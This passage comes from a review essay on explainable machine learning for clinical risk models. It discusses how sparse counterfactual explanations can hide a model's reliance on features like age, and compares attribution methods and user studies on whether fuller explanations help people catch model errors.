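Ramadan and colleagues built these models to demonstrate the problem, so they knew roughly what they would find. But they also reviewed 92 published studies that predicted outcomes within the same hospital stay, and 37 used diagnosis codes from that stay.

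Other researchers have judged similar reliance acceptable. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease* describes models that included do-not-resuscitate orders and palliative care because both were common and clinically relevant among the patients. A second version of the analysis left them out to see how much they mattered. Including them seems reasonable for describing which patients die in hospital, but not for warning a doctor on the day of admission. Even if the two studies produced identical lists of features, a reader would need to know each model's purpose to judge them.

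In the second example, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on doctors' notes to predict whether patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery (*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*). They had 1,956 cases and kept only notes from before the discharge decision. SHAP scores for individual words showed that the model still relied on terms such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Its predictions were therefore based partly on the doctors' plans instead of on how well the patients were recovering.

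Cho and colleagues then masked the suspect words in the training notes and retrained the model. They masked a word only if it had a high SHAP score and was related to a list of discharge terms they had drawn up beforehand. SHAP measured how much the model relied on a word, but they needed the list to judge whether that was too much. Without it, they would have had no reason to treat "discharge" differently from a word about pain or bleeding.

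After the masking, the predicted probabilities matched the outcomes more closely. But the model did not consistently get better at telling the two groups apart, and it missed more of the patients who went home the next day. Cho and colleagues admit that some of the masked words may have expressed legitimate planning. A doctor who writes that a patient will probably go home tomorrow if her pain is under control has made a judgement that could be worth using. Whether a model should use it depends on whether the hospital wants an independent assessment or just an accurate forecast of empty beds.

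### Necessity and sufficiency

A long list is useful only if it ranks the features sensibly, and different methods often rank them differently. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* that this is partly because a feature can matter to a decision in two ways. It is necessary if changing it alone would reverse the decision, and sufficient if the decision would stay the same however the other features changed. Sufficient-feature explanations are based on the second definition.

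They illustrate this with a model that has three features, each either 0 or 1. The model gives a positive decision if

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

For example, suppose x₁ is 1 for patients over 65, x₂ is 1 for those with high blood pressure, and x₃ is 1 for smokers. A positive decision means the program flags the patient as high-risk.

| Over 65 | High blood pressure | Smoker | Score | Flagged? | Necessary for the flag |
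|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.6 | Yes | Age |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 | Yes | Age, blood pressure |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 | Yes | Age, smoking |
| Yes | No | No | 0.4 | No | – |
| No | Either | Either | 0.2 or less | No | – |

Age is necessary in every flagged case. High blood pressure is necessary only for the non-smoker, because an older smoker would still reach 0.5 without it. No single feature is sufficient, since being over 65 contributes only 0.4. Age together with either of the other two is sufficient.

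Few features in a realistic model are always necessary or always sufficient, so Mothilal and colleagues measure both as fractions. Necessity is the share of relevant cases in which changing the feature reverses the decision. Sufficiency is the share of all settings of the other features in which the decision stays positive. If every combination in the example is equally likely, the numbers are:

| Feature | Weight | Necessity | Sufficiency |
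|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.4 | 3 of 3 cases (100%) | 3 of 4 cases (75%) |
| High blood pressure | 0.1 | 1 of 2 cases (50%) | 2 of 4 cases (50%) |
| Smoking | 0.1 | 1 of 2 cases (50%) | 2 of 4 cases (50%) |

Age ranks first in all three columns, but by different margins. It has four times the weight of blood pressure, twice the necessity, and one and a half times the sufficiency. Each number measures something different, so none of them is the true importance of age.

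Counterfactuals mainly show what is necessary for a decision, since they identify changes that would reverse it. Mothilal and colleagues regard attributions as closer to sufficiency, since methods such as SHAP estimate how strongly a feature pushes towards the decision across many settings of the other features. The two kinds of explanation can differ more when features are continuous. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a model that requires 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ to be at least 0.5, where both features run from 0 to 1 and both are at 1, for a total of 0.55. Lowering either x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 would reverse the decision. An attribution would give x₁ a much higher score, but a correct one-feature counterfactual could name x₂.

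They then tested whether the top features from attribution methods were necessary or sufficient for the decision. To test necessity, they let a counterfactual method change only one feature and counted how often the decision reversed. To test sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let the method change the others. In a credit data set with 20 features, changing any one of the top three reversed the decision less than half the time, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the other features while holding the top one fixed almost always reversed it.

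That contrast makes the top features look less important than they are, because it compares one feature with seventeen. The sufficiency results are more informative about omissions. Locking any one of the top three features almost never prevented the method from finding a counterfactual.

### Three rankings of 222 features

Mothilal and colleagues also studied a neural network that predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. It had an AUROC of 0.87 and used 222 features. Nine were demographic, such as race, gender and insurance status, and 13 were triage features, which recorded how ill the patient was on arrival. The other 200 were chief complaints, the reasons patients gave for coming.

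They used DiCE, SHAP and LIME to explain the network's predictions for 200 patients. For DiCE, they scored each feature by how often it changed across a set of counterfactuals. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions for them, and uses that model's weights as scores.

| Method | Group of features it ranked as most important |
|---|---|
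| DiCE | Triage |
| LIME | Chief complaints |
| SHAP | Demographics |

These differences could change someone's opinion of the model. Mothilal and colleagues point out that a person who saw only the LIME scores might consider the network fair, because the patients' complaints seemed to drive its predictions. The other two methods would have prompted questions about the network's use of race, gender and insurance. Using those features might be justified, since demographic details can be valid signals in health care.

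Some of the disagreement may come from how ties were ranked. SHAP gave many complaints scores close to zero, and Mothilal and colleagues assigned tied features the worst rank in the tie, which would push complaints down SHAP's ranking. But the LIME and SHAP scores themselves were also almost uncorrelated, although both methods were explaining the same network.

LIME's ranking of features was also a poor guide to what would reverse a decision. Changing its third-ranked feature produced a counterfactual almost twice as often as changing its first or second. In about a quarter of the cases, the third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the triage nurse's rating of urgency, so a doctor who saw only LIME's top two features would have missed it.

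The three methods each scored all 222 features, so none of these differences was due to length. Making an explanation longer doesn't settle which features matter, since even a complete list can put the feature a doctor should question near the bottom, where few people will look.

The study also shows that a counterfactual can easily omit a feature that another method ranks highly. When Mothilal and colleagues held fixed the feature that LIME or SHAP had ranked first, DiCE still found a counterfactual for every patient.

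### Measuring what a counterfactual leaves out

One way to put a number on such omissions is the completeness measure that Liedeker and colleagues used in their study of mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. As a formula, it is:

completeness = (sum of |φ| for top features that change) / (sum of |φ| for all top features)

Here φ is a feature's attribution score, and the vertical bars mean that its sign is ignored. The top features are those with the highest scores, and Liedeker and colleagues used the top five by SHAP. Completeness is 100% if the counterfactual changes all of the top features and 0% if it changes none.

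The 64-year-old man with a Framingham score of 15 has four single-change explanations that are equally sparse but differ greatly in completeness. If the attributions compare him with a man in his early thirties who has no points for anything, age has an attribution score of 11, total cholesterol and blood pressure have 2 each, and HDL has 0.

| Explanation | Completeness, compared with a man in his early thirties | Completeness, compared with a man of his own age |
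|---|---|---|
| Age 59 | 73% | 0% |
| Blood pressure 139 | 13% | 50% |
| Total cholesterol 199 | 13% | 50% |
| HDL 50 | 0% | 0% |

The blood pressure explanation leaves out 87% of the total in the first comparison, which correctly indicates that the score relies mostly on something else. The last column instead compares him with a man aged 60 to 64 who has points only for age. Age then explains none of the difference between their scores, and the blood pressure explanation covers half of it. Only the comparison has changed, so a clinic that treats mostly older people could report much higher completeness without disclosing anything more about age.

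The number of top features counted also affects the score. With the first comparison and only the top feature counted, the age explanation would score 100% and the other three would score zero. The measure gives full credit for any change, however small, so a counterfactual that altered every feature slightly would count as complete even if nobody could tell from it which feature mattered most.

Completeness also depends on the attribution method, and methods can disagree even about the first few features. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations from SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers. The models were trained on Australian hospital data. One set predicted whether a patient would deteriorate, and the other whether a child would return to hospital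 within 30 days.

| Agreement across methods and runs | Deterioration | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | 84% | 55% |
| Same top two, in any order | 20% | Under 1% |

Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Brankovic and colleagues applied the methods to neural networks and boosted trees and trained each five times, so the models may have relied on different features. The near-zero correlation between LIME and SHAP on the single admission network is clearer evidence that the choice of method matters.

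A low score also doesn't always mean that the reader has missed something useful. For 37% of the boosted-tree model's correct warnings of deterioration, the top SHAP feature was administrative, such as how long the patient had been in hospital. A counterfactual that changed only the patient's oxygen level would get no credit for that feature. A doctor deciding how to treat the patient might still prefer it, but someone checking whether the model relied too much on length of stay would need the feature it left out.

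## What readers infer from a short explanation, and whether a longer one helps them catch errors

When an explanation omits a feature, readers may realise that they don't know how much it matters, in which case they can ask, or they may guess. For example, a patient given an explanation that mentions only his blood pressure might assume that his age hardly counts, and so have no reason to ask about it.

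### Missing information and wrong guesses

The 64-year-old man with 15 Framingham points reads, "If your blood pressure had been 139 instead of 145, your risk would have been moderate." He might draw any of these conclusions:

| Conclusion | Judged by the sentence alone | Judged by the points table |
|---|---|---|
| With a pressure of 139 and nothing else changed, his risk would have been moderate | True | True |
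| The score ignores blood pressure | False | False |
| Blood pressure gives him more points than age | Impossible to tell | False: 2 points against 11 |
| Lowering his cholesterol would not have been enough | Impossible to tell | False: 199 would have been enough |
| A smoker otherwise like him would be at moderate risk with a pressure of 139 | Impossible to tell | False: the smoker would have 18 points |

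The last three conclusions are wrong, but the sentence doesn't contradict them. A reader who answers "impossible to tell" to all three has fully understood the explanation but still knows little about the score.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Yueqing Xuan and others showed 200 participants, most of them laypeople, explanations of models that predicted disease risk. Participants then judged statements about the models as true, false or impossible to infer. Some saw counterfactuals and others saw feature importance scores. A third format was a decision surface, which maps the model's decision for each combination of feature values.

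| Explanation | Accuracy on stated information | Accuracy on unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Feature importance | 0.68 | Below 0.39 |
| Decision surface | 0.85 | Below 0.39 |

For information the explanation hadn't stated, the right answer was always "impossible to infer", and random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time. People who saw counterfactuals did only slightly better, judging the unstated information to be true or false in about 61% of their answers.

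Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, say that laypeople often misread counterfactuals and decision surfaces as showing which features are important. In their example of a heart attack model, cholesterol contributes most to a person's predicted risk, but the smallest change that reverses the prediction is lower blood pressure and more exercise. Someone who sees only the counterfactual may conclude that blood pressure and exercise matter most, while a person shown only the importance scores may believe that lowering cholesterol would be enough to reverse the prediction. Xuan and colleagues therefore propose showing counterfactuals and importance scores together, but they have not yet tested the combination on users.

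In the tests, readers filled the gaps in counterfactuals with false beliefs about feature importance, as critics of sparsity fear. But they made fewer such mistakes with counterfactuals than with the formats they understood better. People who can easily read a decision surface may feel that they understand the whole model, and so answer questions that the surface doesn't give them enough information to answer.

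Counterfactuals' advantage on unstated information may partly reflect confusion rather than caution. A participant who understood nothing and always answered "impossible to infer" would score 0 on stated information and 1 on unstated information, and counterfactuals had the lowest accuracy of the three formats on stated information. The comparison between formats is also loose, because each format leaves different things unsaid and the statements had to differ accordingly. The low accuracy on unstated information is harder to dismiss, since this kind of confusion would have raised it.

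### Whether seeing more of a model exposes its mistakes

If readers fill gaps in an explanation with wrong guesses, the obvious remedy is a fuller explanation. In medicine, people often hope that a fuller explanation will also expose faults in the model. Mesinovic and colleagues interpret earlier work as implying that an explainable model would necessarily reduce bias or at least expose it. They also say that clinicians can often identify wrong features that a model has picked up.

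Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted prices. The researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw a model that used two of the facts, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one that used all eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and half saw only its predictions.

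Anyone could find the model's flaw in its weights. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, even when a flat had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers therefore made up a flat of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, almost as much as the entire floor area.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting the model's price for a new flat, so in that sense they understood it better. But when people estimated the price of the three-bathroom flat themselves, those who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated figure than those who could not.

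| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did visible weights make people correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Two-feature model only; half the participants got a warning about odd flats | Yes without the warning; no significant difference with it |

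Judging from the test statistics, the harm in experiments 1, 2 and 4 was between about a fifth and a little over a third of a standard deviation of people's answers. The effect is modest, but most people would expect it to go in the other direction. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, visible weights did not significantly change how closely people followed the model in the first two experiments, though people who saw the weights made less accurate estimates.

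Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people focused on the weights may not have noticed that the flat was strange. The fourth experiment supports this, because telling participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual largely removed the difference. In the third experiment, people had already looked at each flat and priced it themselves, which may have made them more likely to notice its layout.

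But overload is a slightly odd name for this effect, because it appeared with only two weights on the screen. Nobody in the fourth experiment saw the eight-feature model, and people still corrected the error less when they could see the weights. Another possibility is that the weights made the high price seem reasonable. A reader who wonders why a small flat costs so much can see that it has three bathrooms at $350,000 each, and may not question the price further. The warning would help with either problem, since it told people both where to look and that something might be wrong. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

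The experiments also don't show that a short explanation is better than a long one at exposing errors. The number of features had little effect on whether people corrected the model's mistakes, so the researchers dropped the eight-feature model from the last experiment. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices in general, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. No participants saw counterfactuals. The result is best read as evidence against assuming that people will find a fault just because it is shown to them.

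On ordinary flats, people using any version of the model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. Presenting the model differently did not make them follow it more closely. In the first experiment, people were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their own estimates differed from the two models' predictions by the same amount on average. The extra confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

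### Wrong advice about stroke patients

A smaller experiment found that adding to an explanation did help people reject wrong outputs. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew recruited seven therapists, who averaged about 13 years' experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with none. Participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and rated how far each survivor could move and whether they compensated, for example by leaning the trunk.

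Participants rated each video on their own, then saw a neural network's rating with an explanation, and could change their answer. In one condition, the explanation was a chart of the three most important features according to SHAP. In the other, they also saw counterfactuals described in text, such as how much smaller two joint movements would need to be for the network to give a lower rating. Everyone made eight decisions in each condition, and the researchers chose the cases so that the network was right in three and wrong in five.

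With the counterfactuals added, participants made 29 more right decisions out of 136. Lee and Chew describe this as a 21% reduction in reliance on wrong outputs, but the figure combines two effects. Participants rejected more of the network's wrong ratings, which was good, and also more of its right ones, which was not. The published counts make it possible to separate them:

| | Therapists | Laypeople |
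|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings shown in each condition | 35 | 50 |
| Additional wrong ratings rejected with counterfactuals | 11 (31%) | 28 (56%) |
| Right ratings shown in each condition | 21 | 30 |
| Additional right ratings rejected with counterfactuals | 6 (29%) | 4 (13%) |

The laypeople became much better at telling good ratings from bad. The therapists became more sceptical of both by nearly the same amount. But with seven people and so few decisions, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

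General scepticism helps when the network is wrong five times out of eight. It would help much less in a clinic that used a reasonably accurate model. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and participants as a group change their behaviour by the same proportions as in the experiment. They would reject about five more wrong ratings and about 18 more right ones, so they would make more mistakes overall. This calculation shows how much the result depends on how often the model is wrong, but it isn't a forecast, because people would probably be less suspicious of a model that was usually right.

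The same problem affects the trust ratings. Participants' average trust score was 73.78 out of 100 with the feature chart alone and 45.20 with counterfactuals, which was closer to the network's actual success rate of 37.5% in the selected cases. But anything that lowered trust would have brought the score closer to 37.5%. To test whether counterfactuals made trust more accurate or only reduced it, the researchers would have needed a second set of cases in which the network was mostly right and trust should have risen.

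The benefit also looks smaller in a comparison of people's answers before and after they saw the network's wrong ratings. The therapists' accuracy, measured as an F1 score, fell by 8.6 points with the feature chart and by 2.8 with counterfactuals. The laypeople's fell by 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively. Counterfactuals reduced the loss of accuracy, but people would still have done better without the network in those cases. The counts of rejected ratings don't show how many participants already disagreed with the network before they saw its explanation, and participants who rejected a wrong rating didn't necessarily choose the right one.

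Participants saw the counterfactuals in addition to the feature chart, so they had more to read, and they took an average of 75 seconds per decision instead of 57. They also found the system less useful and more frustrating. In a summary of the study, Lee (2023) says that counterfactuals may reduce over-reliance but increase cognitive burden, and notes a gap between how useful people thought the system was and how much it helped them. The experiment gives some support to the idea that longer explanations can help people catch errors, but it can't show whether the counterfactuals worked because of the information they contained or because they made people stop and think.

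The stroke study and the experiments on flats added different things, so their results need not conflict. The weights gave people a reason for the model's high price, whereas the counterfactuals led them to imagine a case in which the network would have answered differently. Participants in the stroke study also committed to an answer before seeing the network's, as people did in the only experiment on flats where visible weights did no harm. This may have kept the extra detail from distracting them, but it can't explain why the counterfactuals helped, because participants answered first in both conditions of that study.

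If added explanations mainly make people more sceptical, it may be better to show them only to people who trust the system too much. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested this by giving users an explanation against the AI's advice only when they rated their trust as high, with a threshold of 8 out of 10. Users relied less on wrong advice, and the total of wrong advice accepted and good advice rejected also fell, so they didn't simply switch from one error to the other. Their decisions became more accurate in almost all the settings tested. When trust was low, explanations supporting the advice helped by making users less sceptical.

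### What an explanation contains and what a reader can extract

In the experiments on flats, everyone who saw the model's weights had the information they needed to find its flaw. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had found it by looking at the large weight on bathrooms, $350,000, and realising that the model would overprice a small flat with too many of them. They designed the test cases accordingly, and point out that this would have been harder with a hidden model. The participants could see the same weight, but they had not looked for cases in which it would be wrong.

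An explanation contains whatever information someone could work out from it with enough time and the right background knowledge, but a particular reader may extract much less in the time available, even from a single sentence. In the earlier example, a man of 64 was told that he would have been at moderate risk with a blood pressure of 139. A cardiologist with the Framingham table can see that this change removes exactly one point. Since one point was enough to take him out of the high-risk group, he must have had exactly 15. His blood pressure accounts for two of them, so the other 13 come from somewhere else. The cardiologist can therefore tell how much the short explanation leaves out, although not yet that most of those points come from age. The patient can't work this out from the sentence alone.

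Longer explanations contain more information, but much of it may help only readers who know what to compare it with. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* distinguishes between understanding how the model decides, what the right decision would be, and where the model goes wrong. It argues that explanations may improve the first kind of understanding without human intuition, but not the other two. Someone who learns that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom knows more about the model, but to recognise a mistake they also need some idea of what a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat is worth. Doctors likewise need a standard to recognise when a model gives a feature too much weight.

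Readers may also be able to use additional information for one task but not another. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. Participants saw either no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals with single values, or counterfactuals with a range of values for each feature. When the model's prediction and any explanation were on the screen, only people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those who saw no explanation.

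But when participants later had to predict the model's outputs for new houses without its help, no group did better than any other. People apparently used the ranges to interpret the prediction in front of them but didn't learn enough about the model to anticipate the next one. Röber and colleagues call the ranges superior, although the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude only that ranges were better than no explanation on the earlier task.

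People who had seen ranges were also more willing to let the model make the estimate. This was usually sensible in this experiment, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. The researchers did not test them on planted errors, so the result doesn't show that they could tell when the model was wrong. The advantage disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house. People in every group then left most of the decisions to the model.

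A completeness score can't measure how much readers learn from an explanation, because it depends only on the explanation and the model. Researchers have to test the readers, and the results for one group may not hold for another. For this reason, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach argue in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that no single solution will make a system intelligible to everyone. Clinicians may prefer short lists partly because of how much they can take in during a shift. A researcher could check this by giving them short and long lists from a model with a known fault and counting how many clinicians find the fault with each.

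## Ways to keep an explanation short and still disclose what the model relies on

A designer could keep explanations short and hide less by showing several short counterfactuals, comparing the patient with a typical person, giving ranges instead of single values, or adding a line about what the explanation omits. The evidence is stronger for some of these remedies than for others, and some wouldn't tell a reader that the model uses age.

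### Several short counterfactuals

The man of 64 with 15 Framingham points has four explanations that each change one feature, and he would learn more from all four than from one. To produce such a set, a program needs some way to avoid near-copies of the same counterfactual. DiCE, the tool from Mothilal and colleagues, searches for the whole set at once and minimises

average loss + λ₁ × average distance − λ₂ × diversity

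The loss is high for cases that don't get the other decision. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) explains that the distance term keeps the counterfactuals close to the patient and the last term penalises them for resembling one another.

DiCE measures the diversity of a set of counterfactuals as the determinant of the matrix of their pairwise similarities. The similarity of two counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For a set of two, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so diversity is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are one unit apart, and 0.94 if they are three units apart.

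A set of counterfactuals can score well on this measure even if they all change only blood pressure, since values of 139 and 110 are far apart. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than 30 methods and finds that they define diversity differently. Some require only different values, while others require the counterfactuals to change different features. CADEX, for example, repeats the search without the features it has already used. For the man of 64, that would produce four explanations, one each about blood pressure, total cholesterol, HDL and age. A fifth search would fail because nothing else could lower his score. Laugel and colleagues warn that with many other methods, including DiCE, asking for more counterfactuals leads to redundant ones.

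### Importance scores from counting changes

A set of counterfactuals also gives a rough ranking of features. To get DiCE's ranking for the hospital admission network, Mothilal and Tan scored each feature by the share of counterfactuals that changed it. They typically average this share over sets of one to eight counterfactuals.

The score can badly understate reliance on a feature. The man of 70 with 26 Framingham points has four minimal explanations if they are allowed to change age. One changes only age, and the other three each change blood pressure along with two of total cholesterol, HDL and diabetes.

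| Feature | His points | Share of explanations that change it | Share after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 14 | 25% | 25% |
| Systolic pressure | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Total cholesterol | 4 | 50% | 17% |
| HDL cholesterol | 2 | 50% | 17% |
| Diabetes | 3 | 50% | 17% |

Age supplies more than half of his points but gets the lowest score in the third column. Changing age alone can reverse the decision, so it appears in only one explanation, whereas the weaker features reverse it only in combination and appear in several. The last column corrects for this by giving each feature in a three-feature explanation a third of the credit. Even then, age only ties with blood pressure. Age scores zero if the designer locks it.

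*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* proves that the corrected scores match a version of SHAP if every change in every counterfactual is necessary. This version uses the model's decision instead of its numerical output and compares the person with the counterfactuals instead of with the general population.

Without that condition, features that made no difference can get as much credit as those that did. In the paper's example, a counterfactual changes five features. One is essential, three matter only in certain combinations, and the fifth doesn't affect the decision. Counting gives each feature a fifth of the credit, while the SHAP version gives the essential feature 7/12 and the irrelevant one nothing. Sparsity helps here because removing unnecessary changes before counting prevents this error.

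The diversity term can also distort the count, because it favors counterfactuals that change features not yet used. In 98% of the cases Mothilal and Tan tested on a credit data set with 20 features, the two features ranked highest by DiCE's count were ones that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. The correlation between DiCE's scores and those from LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes became negative as the sets of counterfactuals grew. LIME and SHAP are imperfect standards, but a designer who wants to disclose what the model relies on probably shouldn't depend on these counts alone.

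### How people responded to 23 counterfactuals

Bove (2023), in *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, tested whether laypeople benefit from seeing more than one counterfactual. The 109 participants read about a freelance graphic designer whose loan application a model had judged too risky. One group saw a single counterfactual. Another saw 23, each with at most two changes. A third saw the same 23 with tools for comparing them, including filters and a rating of how feasible each change was.

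| | One | 23 | 23 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7 | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.00 |
| Average satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| People who added reasons of their own | 21 | 15 | 11 |
| People who found the explanation complex | 9 | 17 | 17 |

Both groups that saw 23 counterfactuals understood significantly more than the group that saw one, but only the group that also had the tools was significantly more satisfied. When Bove compared the two groups that saw 23 directly, the tools made no significant difference to understanding or satisfaction.

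The third row is relevant to the concern that readers guess at causes the explanation leaves out. When Bove asked people to explain the rejection, most of those who had seen one counterfactual added causes it didn't mention, such as the lack of a savings account or a stable job. Fewer people did this after seeing 23 counterfactuals.

But the larger sets also caused a new mistake. Fifteen people thought they could combine changes from different counterfactuals, including one who wanted Swann to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years. A patient who made the same mistake might think he had to improve his blood pressure, cholesterol and HDL when improving any one of them would have been enough. Designers could say so in a sentence above the list, although Bove didn't test this.

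The understanding questions asked what the counterfactuals were and what would follow from the changes. Higher scores therefore don't show that people had worked out which features the model relied on. The experiment also compared one counterfactual with 23 and tested no number in between, so it can't show whether three or four would have given the same benefit with fewer complaints. Bove suggests testing smaller sets.

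### Comparing the patient with a typical person

The 60-year-old man in the first worked example has a predicted risk of 3.4%, above the 3% threshold. Sun and colleagues would explain his result by comparing him with a typical patient, who has the average value for each measurement and the most common answer to each yes-or-no question. In the invented clinic, the typical patient is 50, has a blood pressure of 125 and an LDL of 110, doesn't smoke, and has a predicted risk of 2.0%.

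They call their measure the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), and it has two versions. SEV⁻ is the count of the fewest replacements that reverse a decision. SEV⁺ starts with the typical patient and counts the fewest features that must take the real patient's values to produce the real patient's decision.

| Features exchanged | Real patient with typical values | Typical patient with the real patient's values |
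|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Systolic pressure | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| LDL cholesterol | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Age and pressure | 2.1% | 3.3% |

SEV⁻ is 1 because either a typical age or a typical blood pressure alone would bring the man below 3%. SEV⁺ is 2 because the typical patient crosses the threshold only with both the man's age and his blood pressure. An SEV⁻ explanation could omit age, but an SEV⁺ explanation would have to include it. From that extra feature, the man would learn that his blood pressure alone doesn't account for the recommendation.

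Sun and colleagues also train models to have low SEVs. To reduce SEV⁻, the training program replaces one feature at a time with its typical value for each person the model flags, and adds a penalty if the lowest resulting prediction is still above the threshold. A similar penalty reduces SEV⁺, and another keeps the typical person below the threshold. Training takes roughly two to three times as long.

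On census data, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, the SEV⁺ penalty had these results:

| Model | Average SEV⁺ before | Average SEV⁺ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.27 | 1.10 | 85% | 85% |
| Neural network | 2.97 | 1.01 | 86% | 84% |
| Boosted trees | 2.66 | 1.03 | 87% | 87% |

In *Improving Decision Sparsity*, Sun and colleagues replace the single typical person with several, one for each cluster of similar people, so that each case is compared with someone more like it. For small decision trees, they search all the trees that are about equally accurate and pick the one with the shortest explanations. The chosen trees had an average SEV of 1.00, the best possible score.

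### Whether a model trained this way still hides reliance

A model with one-feature explanations can still use every feature. In another comparison on the census data, Sun and colleagues trained a logistic regression that gave zero weight to 88% of its inputs, and its average SEV⁺ was 1.95. The version trained for short explanations had shorter ones, with an average SEV⁺ of 1.00, even though none of its weights were zero.

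The penalty also does not discourage a model from relying heavily on a feature that the explanation omits. Suppose the invented clinic's model had a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.08 for each year of age, and a constant of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The man of 60 would still have a risk of 3.4%, and a typical blood pressure would still lower it to 2.9%. His SEV⁻ penalty would be zero in both models, and the sentence about his blood pressure would be the same, even though the second model relies more on age.

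Locking features makes this more serious. Sun and colleagues trained a linear model to predict reoffending and locked age and sex in its explanations. Without the penalty, 34% of the high-risk predictions had no explanation, because giving every unlocked feature its typical value would not have reversed them. After training with the penalty, this share fell to 3%, the average explanation fell from 3.2 features to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. Almost every explanation now named the number of previous offences.

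The 34% figure was a useful warning that age and sex could keep many people in the high-risk group whatever else changed. It may have disappeared because the model now relied less on age and sex, or only because previous offences had become influential enough to reverse most decisions. We can't tell which from the explanations alone. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that restricting explanations may hide a model's biases.

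Choosing a typical person as the reference can also hide a model's faults. For one 23-year-old in the reoffending data, DiCE found that raising his number of juvenile crimes from one to five would have made him low-risk. Sun and colleagues call such explanations nonsensical and prefer their own, which lowered his previous offences from two to one. Theirs is better advice, but someone checking the model would want to know that it would classify the same man as low-risk if he had committed five juvenile crimes.

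### Ranges in place of single values

A range can give more information about a feature without making the list longer. In the house-price experiment published in April 2026, Röber and colleagues produced ranges by searching for a box of counterfactuals instead of a single point. The model had to give the desired answer everywhere in the box, which spanned 10% of each feature's range.

This guarantee requires a larger change. In the earlier linear example with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, lowering blood pressure by 0.98 standard deviations was just enough to reverse the decision. For the new decision to hold even when each of the three features varies by 0.1 in either direction, the score at the centre of the box must be 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.16 below the threshold. Blood pressure then has to fall by 1.30 standard deviations, or about 26 points instead of 20.

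Ranges could also disclose some of what a sparse explanation holds fixed. The man of 64 could read that a blood pressure of 120 to 129 would put him at moderate risk until he turns 70. He would learn that his age matters and when the explanation stops applying, but not that age supplies most of his points. This works only if the method calculates a range for age, which it can't do if the designer fixes age at one value. Röber and colleagues fixed three of their ten features this way, including the postcode.

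In that experiment, ranges helped people estimate prices but did not help them predict the model's outputs afterwards, so there is no sign that ranges revealed more of what the model relied on. Ranges were also only slightly better than single values. Compared with no explanation, people's errors, after a statistical transformation, were 0.16 standard deviations smaller with ranges and 0.12 smaller with single values.

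The extra information seems to have added little time. People in each of the four groups took between 23 and 26 minutes on average to finish.

### A short explanation with a line about what it omits

A more direct remedy would be to keep the short counterfactual and state underneath it which heavily used features it leaves out. The full list would be available on request. This layered display is a proposal, and for the man of 64 it might look like this:

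| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Shown first | If your blood pressure had been 139 instead of 145, your risk would have been moderate. |
| Shown directly below | Your age accounts for 11 of your 15 points. This explanation holds it fixed. |
| Shown on request | Age 11, total cholesterol 2, blood pressure 2, HDL 0, smoking 0, diabetes 0. |

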